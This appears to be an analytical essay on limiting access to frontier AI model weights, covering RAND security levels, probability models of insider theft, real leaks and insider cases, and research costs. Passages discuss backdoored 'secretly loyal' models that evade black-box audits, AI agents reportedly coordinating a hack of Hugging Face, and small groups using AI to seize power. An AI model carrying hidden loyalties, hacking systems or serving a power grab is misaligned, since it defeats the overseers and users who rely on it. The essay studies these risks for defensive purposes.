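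At SL5, RAND divides the weights between two kinds of storage. Training, and any research that needs to read the weights directly, takes place on a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network by any route. Each device used to remove data may hold at most a hundredth of the model, and several people have to approve each removal. For a one-terabyte model, 50 gigabytes a month is 60% of the weights per year, so the protection comes mostly from the approvals. Nobody, however senior, may work with the system alone.

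Every copy that serves users would sit in a device modelled on a hardware security module (HSM). Banks and internet authorities keep cryptographic keys in HSMs, which can sign documents with a key without letting anyone extract it. RAND's version would hold a whole model, answer prompts and allow limited fine-tuning, but its circuits would have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and listed many unsolved design problems, such as how the devices would share weights during training and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from a long series of fine-tuning requests.

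Nobody can read the copies of the weights in these devices, but some researchers would still have direct access to the weights on the isolated network. For that network, RAND relies on supervision and on limits to what can leave the room, and keeps the ceiling of 50 people from SL3. A critic could reasonably ask why the ceiling is no lower for a system meant to withstand the most capable states than for one meant to withstand criminals.

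### Where the numbers came from

RAND based its benchmarks mainly on interviews with 32 experts, although its conclusion gives the number as 31. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and six were other senior staff there. Six worked on information security in government, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier developers, and two specialized in insider threats. More than half had worked at the companies that would have to follow the limits. They knew what the work required, but some also had an interest in keeping the rules bearable.

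RAND listed 38 methods of attack and asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. It showed them the provisional scores, collected objections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores are a rough average. RAND then assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible.

This procedure can explain why a limit on access first appears at SL3, where insiders enter the threat model, but not why the limit is 100 rather than 60 or 200. RAND writes that it adjusted the benchmarks over several rounds of comments and looked for "reasonable compromises" when experts disagreed, without a strict formula. It gives no derivation of 100, 50 or 20 in its account of the method or in the benchmark itself, no estimate of the risk each person adds, and no survey of how many people a developer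 needs. The numbers are probably best read as round figures that a divided group of experts could accept. They still help a company see roughly where it stands. A company where 600 people can run their own code on the weights is well outside what these experts had in mind, but the difference between 95 and 105 people is not meaningful.

Some experts strongly asserted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut would not be necessary, feasible or justified. RAND doesn't report how many experts held each view or what their professions were. Its benchmark goes as low as the first group wanted only for copying, which it limits to 20 people.

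RAND says better interfaces can do much to ease the conflict between limiting access and keeping researchers productive, because researchers could work without being able to copy the weights. This is a good reply to those who thought a reduction infeasible, since fewer people would need the files themselves. Whether it satisfies those who wanted a limit in the low tens depends on how far they trust the interface, because a faulty output cap would effectively give all 100 people behind it direct access.

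The experts didn't agree about output caps either. RAND describes a heated debate in which some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. This weakens the compromise, because anyone who thinks output caps don't work has no reason to accept 100 people having access with a cap in place. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which they overwhelmingly saw as the next step, although it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

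Experts also disagreed more about the higher security levels. Most accepted the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. At SL3, some wanted slightly more protection and others slightly less. Above SL3, a few thought that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Given this disagreement about what security can achieve, they are unlikely to agree on how many people should have access.

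### What has changed since 2024

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, leaves the limits for weights in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level", and added a parallel scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5. A company that wants to protect its insights first has to meet a suitable weight level, partly because the weights can reveal how it built the model. The two levels can still differ, as in the report's example of a company that aims for WSL4 but only ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

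The new scale relies mainly on compartments, which limit what each person can learn. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company defines formal compartments with their own access lists and codewords, and grants privileged access "just in time", when a task requires it. ISL4 adds encryption between compartments and requires two people for access to the most sensitive insights. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

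A headcount limit reduces the number of people who could leak something, while compartments limit each of them to leaking one part. Without compartments, if 100 people have access, a single traitor can give away everything. Compartments work well for insights, which a company can divide by subject. They are harder to apply to weights, because a researcher who needs to run a model usually needs all of it, though a company with several models could still keep a separate access group for each.

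Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. These experts also argued about productivity, but not in the same way as the experts in 2024. Those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its expense mostly agreed that it was both needed and expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost for a particular company.

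Most of the new work on securing weights concerns SL5, which RAND judged out of reach in 2024. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national effort to achieve it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-center operators. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it released the first draft of a standard, version 0.1, in March 2026.

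In their draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set no limit on the number of people with access. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so the omission doesn't mean that they reject RAND's numbers. They do restrict what people with access can do, in some respects more tightly than RAND did.

They place the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network that has no outside connections. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all take place there, as does interpretability research. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and interactive coding is prohibited. Researchers would therefore lose the freedom that RAND's alternatives B and C were designed to preserve, which is to experiment interactively with the weights on an isolated machine, and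 would have to submit each program for approval first.

Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a figure like RAND's 5% a year, and list the threshold among their open questions. They expect the limit to be tight and suggest ways to stay under it, such as stripping out the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only the final answer across the boundary. Like RAND, they assume that the model is much larger than the output people need from it, and they would require other controls if it weren't.

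The draft gives every position at the company one of five sensitivity levels, rather than limiting the number of people as RAND did. The highest level, SenL-5, is for custodians of the weights. Two people must approve any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian. Only custodians may enter the secured areas, called Red Zones, without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The company rescreens custodians every 13 months, compared with every six months in RAND's SL3 benchmark, though it also monitors them continuously and rescreens them if something suspicious turns up.

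The escort rule could make the top group larger than RAND would have allowed. Staff can use the secured network only from Red Zones, which include offices far from the data center, and they do much of their research on that network, outside the enclaves. A company with 300 researchers in Red Zones would have to make them all custodians or have custodians escort the rest all day. Being a custodian doesn't by itself let someone read the weights, because the enclave still accepts only approved code. But every custodian needs the most thorough vetting the company can provide. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can stop a state from placing or recruiting someone, and they suggest that developers may need the government's help.

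## Does a smaller number lower the risk of theft?

If vetting can't reliably catch an employee who works for a foreign state, a company can at least have fewer employees worth recruiting. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Each person with access is a possible route to theft.
2. The routes add up, so more people means more risk.
3. Removing people from the list removes routes without opening new ones.
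4. The routes that remain don't swamp the gain.

Few people would dispute that someone who can copy the weights might steal them, or might have their password stolen by someone who will. The rest of the argument, that giving fewer people access lowers the risk of theft, is less certain.

### A simple model

Let *p* be the chance that an adversary gets the weights through any one person in a given year, whether by bribing that person or by stealing their password. The chance that a single person causes no theft is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *N* people does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

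*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *N* people have access and the company requires two of them for every action that could release the weights, an adversary has to compromise at least two. The probability of that is the chance that at least one person is compromised minus the chance that exactly one is, which is *Np*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). The table assumes that each person's chance of being compromised, *p*, is 0.1% a year.

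| People with access | Chance of theft in a year if one compromised person is enough | Chance if it takes two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The 0.1% figure is an illustrative assumption. The model also treats compromises as independent, meaning that one person's compromise doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

While the risk is low, it is roughly proportional to the number of people, so halving the list halves the risk. Under a two-person rule, halving the list cuts the risk to about a quarter. Adding the rule can lower the risk more than a large cut in the list. The risk is 0.5% for 100 people who need a partner, against 2.0% for 20 people who can act alone. But 1,000 people under the rule are still riskier than 100 without it. The 26% estimate for those 1,000 people is probably too high, because it includes years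 in which two rival adversaries each compromise one person and have no reason to cooperate. On the other hand, the model omits anyone whom an adversary recruited in an earlier year, which lowers the estimate.

The risk of theft depends as much on how long people have access as on how many people have it. A company that gives 100 people access for ten years runs the same total risk as one that gives 1,000 people access for one year.

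Nobody has measured *p*, and the conclusions depend heavily on it. Nevo used a much higher figure in the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published. He argued that no chief executive of a frontier lab has 50 employees whom they trust, with at least 98% confidence, not to steal the weights. Even with 50 people at 98%, the chance that none of them leaks the weights would be 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak would be almost two-thirds. Nevo called this estimate somewhat simplistic and gave no time period. The chance of a leak is about the same with 1,000 people at 0.1%, because the expected number of leaks is one in both cases.

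If each person with access has a 2% chance of causing a theft, cutting the list from 300 people to 100 lowers the total risk only from 99.8% to 87%, and even 20 people would leave a risk of 33%. If the chance is 0.001% per person, the risk with 1,000 people is about 1%, so a painful cut could lower it by at most about one percentage point. RAND's experts disagreed about limiting access to the low tens of people, and some of that disagreement may have been about *p*, the chance per person.

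Nevo's 2% seems too high as an annual rate. Being only 98% sure of a colleague mostly reflects how little one knows about them. Suppose four labs each gave 300 people access for three years, roughly in line with Nevo's "hundreds", and nobody stole anything. If each person had a 0.1% chance of stealing the weights each year, the chance of no thefts would be less than 3%. At 2%, it would be practically zero. But some thefts may have gone unnoticed or unannounced. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

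### When the adversary picks the target

The formula gives everyone the same chance of failing, but a recruiter looks for the most vulnerable person. The benefit of a shorter list then depends on how common vulnerable people are. If one employee in 100 is recruitable, a list of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a list of 20 has an 18% chance. If one in ten is recruitable, the list of 20 still has an 88% chance, so shortening the list does little to stop an adversary who can find that person.

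Rodriguez said that human recruitment seemed incredibly hard to defend against. Nevo replied that it is "a numbers game" because no organization can recruit everyone, and that this is a reason to limit how many people are authorized. The argument is convincing when the adversary can't choose whom it recruits. Suppose a foreign service has recruited one of the 1,400 employees at Quillon, the imaginary developer, without knowing who can access the weights. The chance that the recruit has access is about 7% if 100 employees are authorized and 1.4% if 20 are.

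The case for a smaller group is weaker if the service can find out who is on the list. A smaller group is easier to study, and the service can devote five times as much effort to each of 20 people as to each of 100. If that made each of them five times as likely to give way, *p* would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the 20 would carry the same 9.5% risk as the original 100. Five times the effort probably doesn't make a person five times as likely to give way, though, and the company can also concentrate its vetting and monitoring on fewer people. Nevo said there is a lot of evidence that somebody around a compromised person usually suspects it, so detection depends heavily on whether they report it.

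Who loses access can matter more than how many people do. Imagine 100 people with access, of whom ten each have a 0.91% chance of giving an adversary access and the other 90 each have a 0.01% chance. The combined risk is 9.6%. If the company cuts the number to 20 but keeps all ten vulnerable people, the risk falls only to 8.8%. A random cut would lower it to about 2%, and a cut that removed all ten would lower it to 0.2%. The company doesn't know who the ten are, and its cut won't be random, because it will tend to keep administrators and senior engineers, who may well be the people an adversary targets most.

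### Shared weaknesses and new routes

People on an access list can be compromised together, because they use the same kind of laptop and the same login system, and may share a grievance after an unpopular company decision. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers used one company's software updates to plant backdoors in 18,000 organizations. A smaller attack of this kind could take over the computers of everyone on a list at once.

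Where one compromised person is enough for a theft, this kind of clustering makes the formula overstate the risk for a given *p*, because the compromises are concentrated in fewer years. Under a two-person rule, clustering can greatly increase the risk. Adding a 1% annual chance of a single incident that compromises everybody raises the modeled risk under the rule from 0.5% to 1.5% for 100 people, and from 0.02% to 1.0% for 20 people. Cutting the list from 100 to 20 then reduces the risk by about 30%, compared with about 96% if compromises were independent.

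Cutting the number of people with access can also create new ways to steal the weights. Researchers who lose access still have experiments to run, and some will keep an old checkpoint or ask a colleague who still has access to run their code without reading it. RAND's experts thought that leading states would have more than an 80% chance of exploiting less secure copies of sensitive data at an ordinary technology company. A company that removes people's access without tracking down the spare copies may end up more exposed to theft. Limiting access to a very small group also concentrates power over the model, which is a separate danger from theft.

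### Bribery compared with hacking

RAND's published expert scores give some idea of how theft through people compares with other routes. Each score is the estimated chance that a single operation by a given class of attacker would succeed with a given method. A score of 1 means up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%.

| Method | Amateurs | Opportunistic professionals | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
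|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery and willing cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access after a break-in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tampering with code the company builds on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

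The jump from 1 to 4 for bribery and extortion comes at the level where RAND introduces limits on the number of people with access. Placing a candidate takes more resources, and the experts thought only states had much chance of succeeding.

RAND counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if the theft needed further steps, so a 4 for bribery doesn't mean that a syndicate has a 60–80% chance of getting the weights by bribing someone. Each score is for the most capable attacker in its class against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. The scores describe an operation against a whole company, so they can't serve as *p*, the risk from one employee. RAND gives no separate scores for companies with 20 and 1,000 people on the list, so the table can't show how much cutting the list would help. The experts mostly agreed about hacking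 but differed widely on the human methods.

Still, at least one form of hacking in every class scores as high as bribery or higher, which weakens the case for relying on a short list. A shorter list helps against some hacking because fewer employees have a login worth stealing. It helps much less against an attacker who tricks any employee into opening a bad link and then moves from that computer to the servers. Nevo described roughly this attack when Rodriguez asked what worried him most. An unknown flaw in the storage software could also let an attacker read the files without using anyone's account.

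An attacker with stolen administrator credentials can bypass the access list too. If Quillon cut the list from 24 names to ten, the list would shrink by 58%. But the administrators, emergency holders and others who can copy the model on their own would keep their access, so the number of people with unilateral access would fall only from 63 to 49, or by 22%.

Limiting the number of staff with access would not have prevented the 2026 theft from Mistral, the French AI developer. A group called TeamPCP took 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral linked the breach to a contaminated software development kit, a package of tools that programmers build into their own software, and said its core systems were unaffected.

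RAND warns that strong security against one kind of attack doesn't protect a company from the others, and Nevo calls security a weakest-link game. To include this in the model, let *q* be the annual chance of a theft that doesn't depend on the people on the list. If *q* is 1%, cutting the list from 100 people to 20 lowers the total risk from 10.4% to 3.0%. If *q* is 20%, the same cut only lowers it from 27.6% to 21.6%. The cut still helps in the second case, but a company with such weak software would do better to fix the software first.

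### Two leaks of model weights

In February 2023, Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers. CyberScoop reported that Meta gave them the weights but said it would approve people case by case. On March 3, a week after Meta began receiving requests, somebody posted the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, and anyone could then download it.

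The number of people who could have leaked Meta's LLaMA model was not public. The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023) wrote to Meta that June to ask how many researchers it had approved and how it had vetted them. If Meta had approved 1,000 researchers, and each had a 0.07% chance of leaking the model in any given week, the chance of a leak in the first week would have been about 50%. With 50 researchers and the same rate, the chance would have been 3.4% in the first week but more than 80% over a year. A shorter list would probably have delayed the leak rather than prevented it.

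If Meta wanted to keep the model private, its larger mistake was handing out complete copies. The senators asked whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. Either would have let researchers use the model without being able to post the files. The researchers weren't Meta's employees, and Meta couldn't watch what they did with their copies, so their rate of leaking is weak evidence of how often vetted staff on monitored machines would leak.

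The leak of a Mistral model in early 2024 also came from outside the company. After a model called Miqu appeared online, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. Miqu was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder. It beat every language model except GPT-4 in one benchmark.

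Mensch mentioned only a few selected customers, but also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". He didn't say how many people at those customers could open the files. Giving access to fewer of Mistral's own staff would have made no difference. Giving the model to fewer customers might have helped, and keeping it on Mistral's servers would have. The watermark may have helped to trace the copy, but it didn't stop anyone from using it.

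A count of organizations can be misleading, as a later incident shows, although it involved use of a model and not its weights. Anthropic had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to 40 companies. Fortune (2026) covered a report in April that an unauthorized group had been using the model since its release, and Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a vendor. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across the 40 companies had access, which he thought made a leak nearly inevitable.

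### Insider cases at AI companies

Insiders have stolen from AI companies. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding was setting up an AI company in China when he took them. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The department's account doesn't mention model weights.

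The jury also found Ding guilty of economic espionage, but a judge overturned that verdict in August. The evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, as Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

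Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They had reason to stress the number, because they were arguing that Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. If the number is roughly right, Google could have removed almost everyone's access without affecting anyone's work. Whether that would have stopped Ding depends on whether his job required the documents, and a Justice Department official did say that he abused "privileged access".

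Ding copied the documents by pasting text into a notes app and uploading the results as PDFs. A Google security manager testified that this stripped out the information identifying the material as Google's and so evaded the company's security systems, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. This method works for two thousand pages of plain text, which take up a few megabytes, but not for a terabyte of weights, so a thief would need a method that is easier to notice. Ding's copying went on for about a year, though, and he was still working at Google eight months after it ended.

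OpenAI has similarly alleged that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (2026). Apple denies the allegation and says its own review found no supporting evidence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). The files were about hardware, so limiting access to weights wouldn't have protected them. The number of employees who could open them isn't public.

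The most serious recent accusation is against an OpenAI engineer whom the FBI arrested in October 2026. No court has decided the case. Prosecutors charged the engineer with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026), that the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's family.

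*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes an engineer accused of planting a recorder in a room the engineer had no authority to enter. If the charge is true, the target was conversation, and anyone able to slip into the room could have planted the device. According to the complaint, the engineer had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives sat. An insider could use the same kind of search to find out who has access to the weights, which makes it harder to keep a short list secret.

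Tucker's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had no indication that the accused engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights. The statement doesn't establish whether the engineer had permission to access them. If not, limits on access may have helped by leaving someone willing to spy on the company without an easy way to copy the model.

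## What a small group costs

A rule that keeps the weights from a spy on staff also keeps them from honest employees, most of whom wanted them for work. This slows some of that work, which includes checking whether the model is safe. The few people who keep their access gain power over the model, and fewer others are in a position to notice how they use it. How serious these problems are depends largely on whether people need the weight files themselves or only something a computer can produce from them.

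### Slower research

Some debugging and interpretability tools don't fit any of RAND's three interfaces. But a company can rewrite software, so this doesn't show how many tasks really need the weight files.

Suppose a model starts producing nonsense after a move to new chips. An engineer can run the same prompt on the old and new machines and compare the intermediate results. A restricted interface could do this comparison and report the first layer where the results differ. But if the weight file is damaged, or the engineer doesn't yet know what to compare, someone may have to look at the files directly.

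Engineers who make models run faster can do a lot of their work without the real weights. Multiplying two matrices takes about the same time whatever numbers are in them, so the engineers can tune their code on a model of the right shape filled with random numbers. This doesn't work for compressing the weights into fewer bits, because the loss of quality depends on the actual values. For that work, a test service could still run the engineers' code on the real weights and return only timings and scores.

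Researchers can also fine-tune a model on new examples through an interface. A new training method is harder to accommodate because it may need its own loss function, and RAND warns that custom loss functions can leak the weights. A researcher who invents such a method would need an environment with an output cap.

Interpretability is the hardest case. Much of it studies activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Researchers record them, look for patterns that match a concept, and change them to see how the output changes. This can all be done on the developer's servers, but RAND's certified functions return only final-layer results and gradients for the inputs, so the security team would have to approve more functions. Other interpretability work examines the weights themselves, for example to trace how one layer feeds the next. The code for this work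 has to read the weights, even if the researcher receives only a chart.

An output cap suits this work if researchers do their analysis inside the capped system. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each token produces 8,192 numbers per layer, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. RAND's quota of 1 gigabyte a month would let a researcher export one layer's activations for about 61,000 tokens, or all 80 layers' for about 760. Studying millions of tokens on another machine would require far more, but the quota is ample for researchers who export only their results.

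Getting each program approved in advance, as Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for SL5 requires, would take researchers much more time. An investigation of 30 five-minute steps, each depending on the result of the last, takes two and a half hours if the researcher can work freely. If the researcher has to wait an hour for approval before each step, it takes 32.5 hours, or about four working days, and many researchers would give up on the question.

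RAND expects SL4 to require much larger compromises on productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the SL4 software review because they depend on so much outside code, and a company would have to put great effort into securing them or building its own. The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that experts expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

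The productivity objection is therefore fairly weak for routine fine-tuning and for making models faster, where the main expense is the one-time work of building better tools. It is much stronger for open-ended debugging and interpretability, where researchers often can't say in advance what they need to see.

### Safety work and outside scrutiny

Some of the people who would lose access are testing whether the model is dangerous. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators already have only black-box access, which means they can query the model and read its replies but can't look inside. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that deeper access would help evaluators find dangerous capabilities that prompts alone fail to reveal. They also want evaluators to have more time.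 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Experiments in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) support the worry about black-box testing. Researchers built models of three sizes that were secretly loyal to a particular person or organization, then tried a range of black-box auditing techniques on them. Auditors did better once they knew whom the models were loyal to, but still caught few of the models.

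Outside investigators can get only narrow access even after a serious incident. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for the safety group Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the three had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. Limiting who can read the weights doesn't require any of these restrictions. OpenAI could have let the investigators query the model for a month without giving them its weights.

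Supporters of a small group can reply that most safety work needs queries, activations or fine-tuning, not copies of the weights. Developers can even provide some of what Charnock and colleagues call white-box access, which includes activations, gradients and fine-tuning, through an API while keeping the weights on their own servers.

Goyal and colleagues tested how much each kind of access helps. In their most relevant experiment, they trained small neural networks called probes to distinguish lies from honest replies in transcripts from four open-weight language models. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random lie above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internals. They averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and activations from one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts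 and that layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

These probes needed very little data from inside the model. Goyal and colleagues reduced the activations for each reply to 256 numbers, about a kilobyte. The data for 3,000 replies would total 3 megabytes, which could leave RAND's example server in under eight hours at its cap of 400 kilobytes an hour.

Seeing inside the model helped auditors more on some tasks than others. It barely helped them measure whether a simple classifier favoured one group over another, where extra queries helped more. It was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, a task on which auditors who saw only the prediction did no better than chance.

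However, Goyal and colleagues didn't test what reading the weights would add to activations. They mention an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered a model's hidden objective while a team with only an API did not, but the training data may have made the difference. Their results also give reason for caution about activations, because the average score of probes with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies the probes hadn't been trained on.

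A better argument for giving some outsiders the weights is that an auditor who uses the developer's interface has to trust the developer. The developer could send activations from a different model, although Goyal and colleagues think activations from many layers are harder to fake than a single answer. An auditor with the weights could run the model and check. The auditor wouldn't have to take a copy home. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive information. But anyone who could read the weights in such a room would still count toward the limit.

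Giving outsiders deeper access to a model creates security risks even if they never obtain the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out parts of a model's architecture from token probabilities, or carry know-how from one company to another. They think developers can probably manage these risks with measures such as temporary accounts, escorts and confidentiality agreements, though all of these take staff time.

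Researchers can also develop methods on open-weight models, which they can inspect in full, and then apply them to a private model through an interface. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2025 that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had published the weights of their frontier models. Results don't always carry over from one model to another, though. In the lie-detection experiment, probes for Mistral's model kept improving with access to deeper layers, while those for the other models barely improved after the first layer.

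*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, calls for outside safety researchers to have the same access to models as a developer's employees. It focuses mainly on using the best models to speed up research, which requires only queries. A commenter replied that access for studying models is about as important, and requires fine-tuning, a view of the model's internals and the ability to write the start of its reply. Neither called for copies of the weights.

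The commenter also expected developers to rely less over time on trusting their employees. That would give developers a reason to build fine-tuning interfaces that are safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access, and those interfaces would be easier to open to outsiders. If this is right, people who want to limit access to the weights and people who want more outside scrutiny should be asking for much the same software.

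Working outside an AI company may not be a great handicap at the moment. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck guessed that a well-connected safety researcher would learn about as much from a job at a frontier company as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median view among company staff Buck asked was similar. The estimate covers only information, not the benefit of working with the newest models. Buck expects the gap to grow if AI starts to speed up its own development.

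A company's own safety staff have the more immediate problem of competing for access. If only 50 people may work with the weights directly, each interpretability researcher competes for a place with an engineer whose work brings in revenue. The commenter on *Model access for third-parties* feared that even the use of a leading company's best models might be limited to a narrow group, possibly working in secret, and that safety staff might be left out.

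### Power in fewer hands

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI systems they use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without oversight, they could start using it to consolidate power. Coups have traditionally needed many people, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan, but a small group with highly advanced AI to do the work might need hardly anyone else.

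Giving more people the weights isn't an obvious remedy, because a thief could use a stolen model for the same purpose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* makes this point too. What the small group controls also matters. Someone who can copy the weights can run the model where the company can't see it. Someone who can direct the model can give it tasks, perhaps with its safeguards off and using a large share of the company's computers. Someone who can retrain the model can change how it behaves for everyone who uses it.

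Limiting who can read the weights reduces the number of people who can copy the model, but not necessarily the number who can direct its use. An executive who has never opened a weight file may have more control over how the model is used than the engineers who look after the files. A company could let 20 people copy the weights and 2,000 query the model, and any of the 2,000 might notice if it became more capable or started to behave strangely. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes the danger that arises when the company also hides the model from nearly everyone without access to the weights.

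Multi-party authorization is better at stopping one person from secretly copying the weights than at stopping a group. Suppose 20 people can approve one another's requests to copy the weights, and five of them are plotting together. If they can choose their approvers, they can approve each other's requests, and the rule doesn't stop them. If software picks one of the other 19 people at random, the chance of getting a fellow plotter is 21%. If it picks two, the chance that both are plotters is 3.5%. Anyone who refuses a request also becomes a witness. If all 20 are plotting together, only an approver from outside the group can help, preferably one whom the executive can't fire.

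RAND's two-person rule and security reviews don't cover ordinary use of the model, so an executive could give it a harmful task without anyone's approval. RAND does advise against having a separate API for sufficiently capable models that bypasses the usual limits and monitoring, but this advice can restrain an executive only if someone else can check whether such an API exists.

Letting more people read the logs would help with that, provided that the group with access to the weights can't edit them. At SL4, RAND wants hardware to prevent changes to the monitoring logs, and wants staff to know whom to tell about suspected illegitimate access, including the FBI if a senior official of the company is involved. The logs could be read by safety staff, a board member or an outside auditor, none of whom would need access to the weights. But the logs also show who works with the weights, which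 would be useful to a recruiter, so a company has reason not to show them to everyone.

A log is less useful against a secret loyalty, because the retraining that instilled it may look routine. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned samples. That is encouraging, because data reviewers don't need to read the weights either. But they need to see all the data, and the people running the training must not be able to swap it after the review.

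Together, these measures address much of the concern about secret copying. They address the concern about directing or retraining a model only if outsiders can see what the small group does and have the authority to stop it.

### Keeping the system running

A very small group may also be unable to fix a system that fails at night. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. If two people must act together, it takes more than eight, before allowing for holidays and illness. Most repairs don't involve reading the weights, so 20 people can probably cover one system. They may struggle if they also have to look after training and several data centers.

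At SL5, RAND accepts the risk that strict security will cause permanent data loss or prolong an outage. If someone loses a key that protects the weights, neither the key nor the data it protects can be recovered. Spare copies under separate keys would make such a loss less likely, but the company would have to guard every copy. Even when the service is down, staff may not break a security rule, for example by connecting an outside device to the isolated network to diagnose a fault.

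### What would count as evidence

No developer seems to have published a measurement of how much restricting access to its weights slows research. A company could randomly assign similar projects to either a restricted interface or its usual tools, then compare how long the projects took and how many were abandoned. A small difference would be evidence that a small group is workable, as long as the trial included messy debugging and new interpretability work.

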